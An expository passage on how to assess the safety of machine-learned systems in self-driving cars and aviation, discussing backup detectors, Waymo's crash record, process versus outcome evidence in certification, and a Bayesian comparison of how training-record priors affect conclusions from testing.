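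A detector and its backup need to be considered together, because better training can reduce the detector's errors without making the car safer. In an invented example, a detector misses 10 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters and a radar check catches 9 of them, leaving one undetected. Better training then halves the detector's misses to 5. If the radar was already catching the 5 pedestrians that the detector now finds, it catches 4 of the remaining 5, and one is still undetected.

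Burton admits that the final step is inductive. No matter how many tests of individual weaknesses a model passes, engineers still need a "leap of faith" to infer its failure rate on the road, because nobody knows exactly how often each dangerous situation occurs. Good evidence makes the leap smaller. He wants researchers who propose a safety method to show that it reduces safety-related failures and improves the property it targets.

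### Waymo's crash record

Crash statistics require much less inference than a training record does. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared Waymo's crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent for Waymo's cars (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because there were few such crashes. Most of the team worked for Waymo. The distance is also too short to support much of a conclusion about deaths, because a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would produce only about 0.6 deaths over that distance.

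Even so, this is much stronger evidence of safety than any score on a dataset. It measures the complete service, including several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, the planning software, maintenance, remote staff and the company's choice of where and when to operate. Waymo also changed its software during those miles. To isolate the effect of the training objective, someone would have to compare crashes between two fleets that differ only in that objective. Because serious crashes are so rare, detecting a modest difference could take hundreds of millions of miles.

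### Process or outcome

Some engineers argue that only outcomes count, because a carefully logged training run can still produce a bad model. Many measurable properties of trained networks, such as flatness, also predict failures poorly. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a milder concern from the FAA, which objects to the draft standard's emphasis on development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA wants evidence about the finished product, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs.

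The argument for process evidence is that outcome data come too late or are too sparse. Nobody can fly an aircraft for three billion hours before approving it, and if a fleet's failure rate is measured from crashes in service, the harm has already occurred. Aviation has long accepted disciplined development as part of the evidence for software whose failure rate cannot be established by testing.

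A calculation shows when the disagreement matters. Suppose a system is either good or bad, and it passes every test. An assessor who ignores the training record starts with a 50% belief that it is good, while one who is impressed by the record starts with 90%:

| | Belief after tests, starting from 50% | Belief after tests, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Good: 1 failure in 10,000 trials. Bad: 1 in 100. Tests: 500 trials | 99.3% | 99.9% |
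| Good: 1 failure in a billion hours. Bad: 1 in 10 million. Tests: 1 million hours | 52% | 91% |

In the first case, the test results are enough to decide the question, so the training record hardly matters. In the second, a million hours of flawless operation barely change either assessor's view, so the decision depends almost entirely on how much confidence the training record justified.

For conventional aircraft software, decades of service give some basis for judging what failure rate to expect from a good development process. Trained networks have almost no such history, since EASA's first formal approvals were expected only at the end of 2025, for less critical functions. An assessor can check that a training record is complete and that the test data stayed separate from the training data, but has little basis for inferring a failure rate from a good training process until enough systems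 with good records have been in service.
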